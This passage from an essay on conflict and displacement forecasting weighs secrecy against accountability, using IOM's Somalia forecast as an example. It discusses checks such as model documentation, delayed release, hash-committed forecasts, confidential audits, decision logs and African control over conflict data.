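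False alarms also cost money. If a published warning adds one percentage point to the interest rate on $1 billion of new borrowing, the government pays an extra $10 million a year. Investors may cancel a factory, and the people who would have worked there have no way of knowing why.

A detailed map can help attackers even when the forecast is right. If it shows which district people will flee, a militia can block the roads out, recruit among the displaced or tax the aid that follows. The records behind the forecast may also identify the few people who could have supplied them.

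Secrecy may also produce franker forecasts, because an official who expects the public to read a ranking may be tempted to leave out an ally. And since an operator cannot recall a published forecast, it has good reason to start with less detail when the danger is uncertain and publish more later.

#### IOM's forecast for Somalia

IOM gave less geographic detail in its forecast for Somalia for April to June 2026, which put the number of newly displaced people at 304,362. The Economist mentions this right after a warning that predictions can draw unwelcome attention to newly vulnerable people, but it does not quote IOM's reason. Protecting those people is a plausible reason, but IOM may also have had less confidence in its local estimates, since its tracking by then covered only five of Somalia's 90 districts, according to Arab News' *Drought displaces tens of thousands in Somalia*.

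IOM probably had more detailed results. IOM's *Movement Projections Overview* (2024) describes an earlier version of the model that worked district by district. It assumed that neighbouring districts would respond in similar proportions to similar conditions, and it used ACLED's CAST for expected conflict and a seasonal outlook for the climate. The April forecast used an upgraded version, which may work differently.

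Withholding local figures makes the forecast harder to test. Suppose a model predicts that 24,000 people will flee district A, 4,000 will flee district B and 2,000 will flee district C. If 2,000 people actually flee A and 24,000 flee C, the regional total of 30,000 is still correct, but an agency that relied on the local forecasts will have sent most of its supplies to the wrong place. Only someone with access to the local forecasts can find that error.

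Other details could be published at little risk. On 24 April, IOM's *Drought displaces nearly 62,000 in Somalia as climate shocks intensify* (2026) projected that drought would displace nearly 125,000 more people in the same quarter. That is about 41% of the 304,362, yet drought accounted for three in four new displacements in the five districts IOM had surveyed. Fighting and floods may matter more elsewhere, or the two figures may come from different models. A national breakdown by cause would help show which explanation is right without identifying any district.

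The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for current, local forecasts and their sources. It is much weaker for a description of the model or for forecasts whose period ended years ago, and it does not justify withholding any of these from an auditor with the right clearance.

### Checks that do not need full publication

#### Model documentation

An operator can describe a model without revealing its current forecasts or its informants. Marwala asks who created the model, what data it uses, what it assumes and how its creators measure its performance over time. Answering these questions is a reasonable minimum for disclosure, and the VIEWS team has published answers to most of them.

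The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) names IBM as the partner that helped develop its model and the Danish and Dutch foreign ministries as supporters, so critics at least know whom to question. It also reports that the model uses 148 indicators and 18 open data sources.

More secretive institutions can keep such records internally. Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. The rule does not cover forecasts or intelligence reports, such as the one on the Chinese ship.

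#### Delayed release

ACLED already releases its event records to researchers later than to paying customers. For a three-month displacement forecast, an operator could publish the district figures a year later. By then the figures would be of little use to most attackers, but evaluators could still check them. A fixed delay is not always safe, because displaced people may stay in the same camp for years, so someone should review the local situation before each release.

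#### Forecasts logged in advance

Contestants in the VIEWS challenge publicly committed to their forecasts before the test period began. Some humanitarian forecasts create a similar record. On 20 March 2025, *Somalia* (2025), from the EU's humanitarian aid department, DG ECHO, reported that IOM and the Danish Refugee Council projected that the number of displaced people would rise by more than 230,000 between April and June. Anyone can compare that figure with later counts.

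An operator can also commit itself to a forecast while keeping it secret. It runs the forecast file through a hash function, which turns the contents into a short code, and publishes only the code. When the operator later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor recomputes the code. If even one number in the file has changed, the new code will not match the published one. Security researchers use this method to prove when they found a software flaw.

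The operator needs to add a long random string to the file, because otherwise someone could try plausible forecasts until one produced the same code. It also needs to publish exactly one code a month, because an operator that published 50 could later reveal only its most accurate forecast.

#### Confidential audit

Marwala, writing for UNU, calls for independent international bodies "with real authority" to audit high-risk AI systems under standards that do not force states to disclose sensitive capabilities. No such body audits conflict forecasts today, but smaller versions of the idea have worked.

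In Canada, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts from internal intelligence reports and published the results in 2014. They found the forecasts well calibrated but somewhat too cautious. The audit was not fully independent, because Barnes had worked in Canadian intelligence. Still, the study showed that a government can publish the accuracy of its analysts' forecasts without releasing the reports.

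An audit has little effect if nobody has to act on it. The Pentagon's target database still contained the outdated entry for the Minab school years after government auditors had publicly criticised it. An auditor of warning systems would need the power to demand a reply by a set date and to tell parliament if none came.

#### Decision logs

A decision log records each warning above the threshold, who received it, what they decided and why. The EU's action plans and two-year reports form part of such a log. The US Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer must document the technical and operational reasons for each exception to the department's AI rules. That log covers exceptions rather than warnings, but it shows that recording reasons is practical.

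Officials who fear blame may write as little as possible or hold the real discussion by phone. Keeping the log closed to everyone except auditors for several years would reduce that temptation. Judging officials on whether their reasons made sense at the time would also reduce it, since a sensible decision to ignore a 5% risk will sometimes be followed by a war.

### Contesting a warning

Governments and communities sometimes know that a forecast is wrong before others do. EU law requires credit rating agencies to notify a country at least one full working day before publishing its rating, so that the country can point out factual errors, though it can't veto the rating. A conflict forecaster could follow the same rule for national scores, but the notice might also give a repressive government a day to act before the score is public.

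Hunger warnings provide an example of a government disputing a warning. The IPC, a UN-backed system for classifying food crises, lets governments take part in its analysis, and an independent committee reviews evidence of famine. Sudan's government suspended its participation in December 2024, but shortly afterwards the committee still reported that famine was spreading. The government could object to the warning but not block it, which is probably the right balance when the government is a party to the war.

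Communities have fewer options. UCDP invites corrections to individual events, but a villager would need to know that the record exists, find it online and write to researchers in Sweden. A monitoring group that the community trusts could do this for them and could also contest omissions from the data, such as attacks that nobody reported.

#### African control over data and analysis

The problem is greatest in Africa. Institutions in Europe and the United States run VIEWS, CAST, Conflict Forecast and the GCRI, all of which assess African countries. The African Union has its own Continental Early Warning System, but ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, notes that the system predates the wide operational use of machine learning.

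In June 2024 the African Union's Peace and Security Council held its first session on AI and acknowledged a "regulatory vacuum". iAfrica reports that a call for a common African position followed in March 2025, a workshop in Kigali that November produced a plan to add AI to the warning system, and an advisory group met in Nairobi in December. The Kigali plan has no means of enforcement, no rules on liability and no safeguards for civilians. Most regional offices also lack the technical capacity to use AI tools.

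Owning the data would not be enough to change this. African Arguments' *Africa's Next Peace Frontier Is Digital Sovereignty* argues for investment in infrastructure and institutions, because even where digital platforms exist, African organisations have limited ability to analyse and govern their contents. Analysts who can't rerun a forecast can dispute a wrong death toll but can't show how much the error changed the score.

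Proposals differ on who should have control. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa* suggests that the Union adopt non-binding principles on AI surveillance in armed conflict and include AI risks in its early warning work. *Beyond Replication* gives communities a larger role, proposing that the Union help local civil society groups and peacebuilders keep control of the data and technology behind conflict analysis.

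The difference matters most when a government is one of the armed parties. If its security ministry controls the national conflict data, the government can remove its own attacks from the record before they reach any model. Local groups can keep a second record, but they are easier to threaten and may support the other side. A regional office could store both records separately and run the forecast on each to show how much the disagreement changes the result. It could do this without deciding which record is true or publishing contributors' names.
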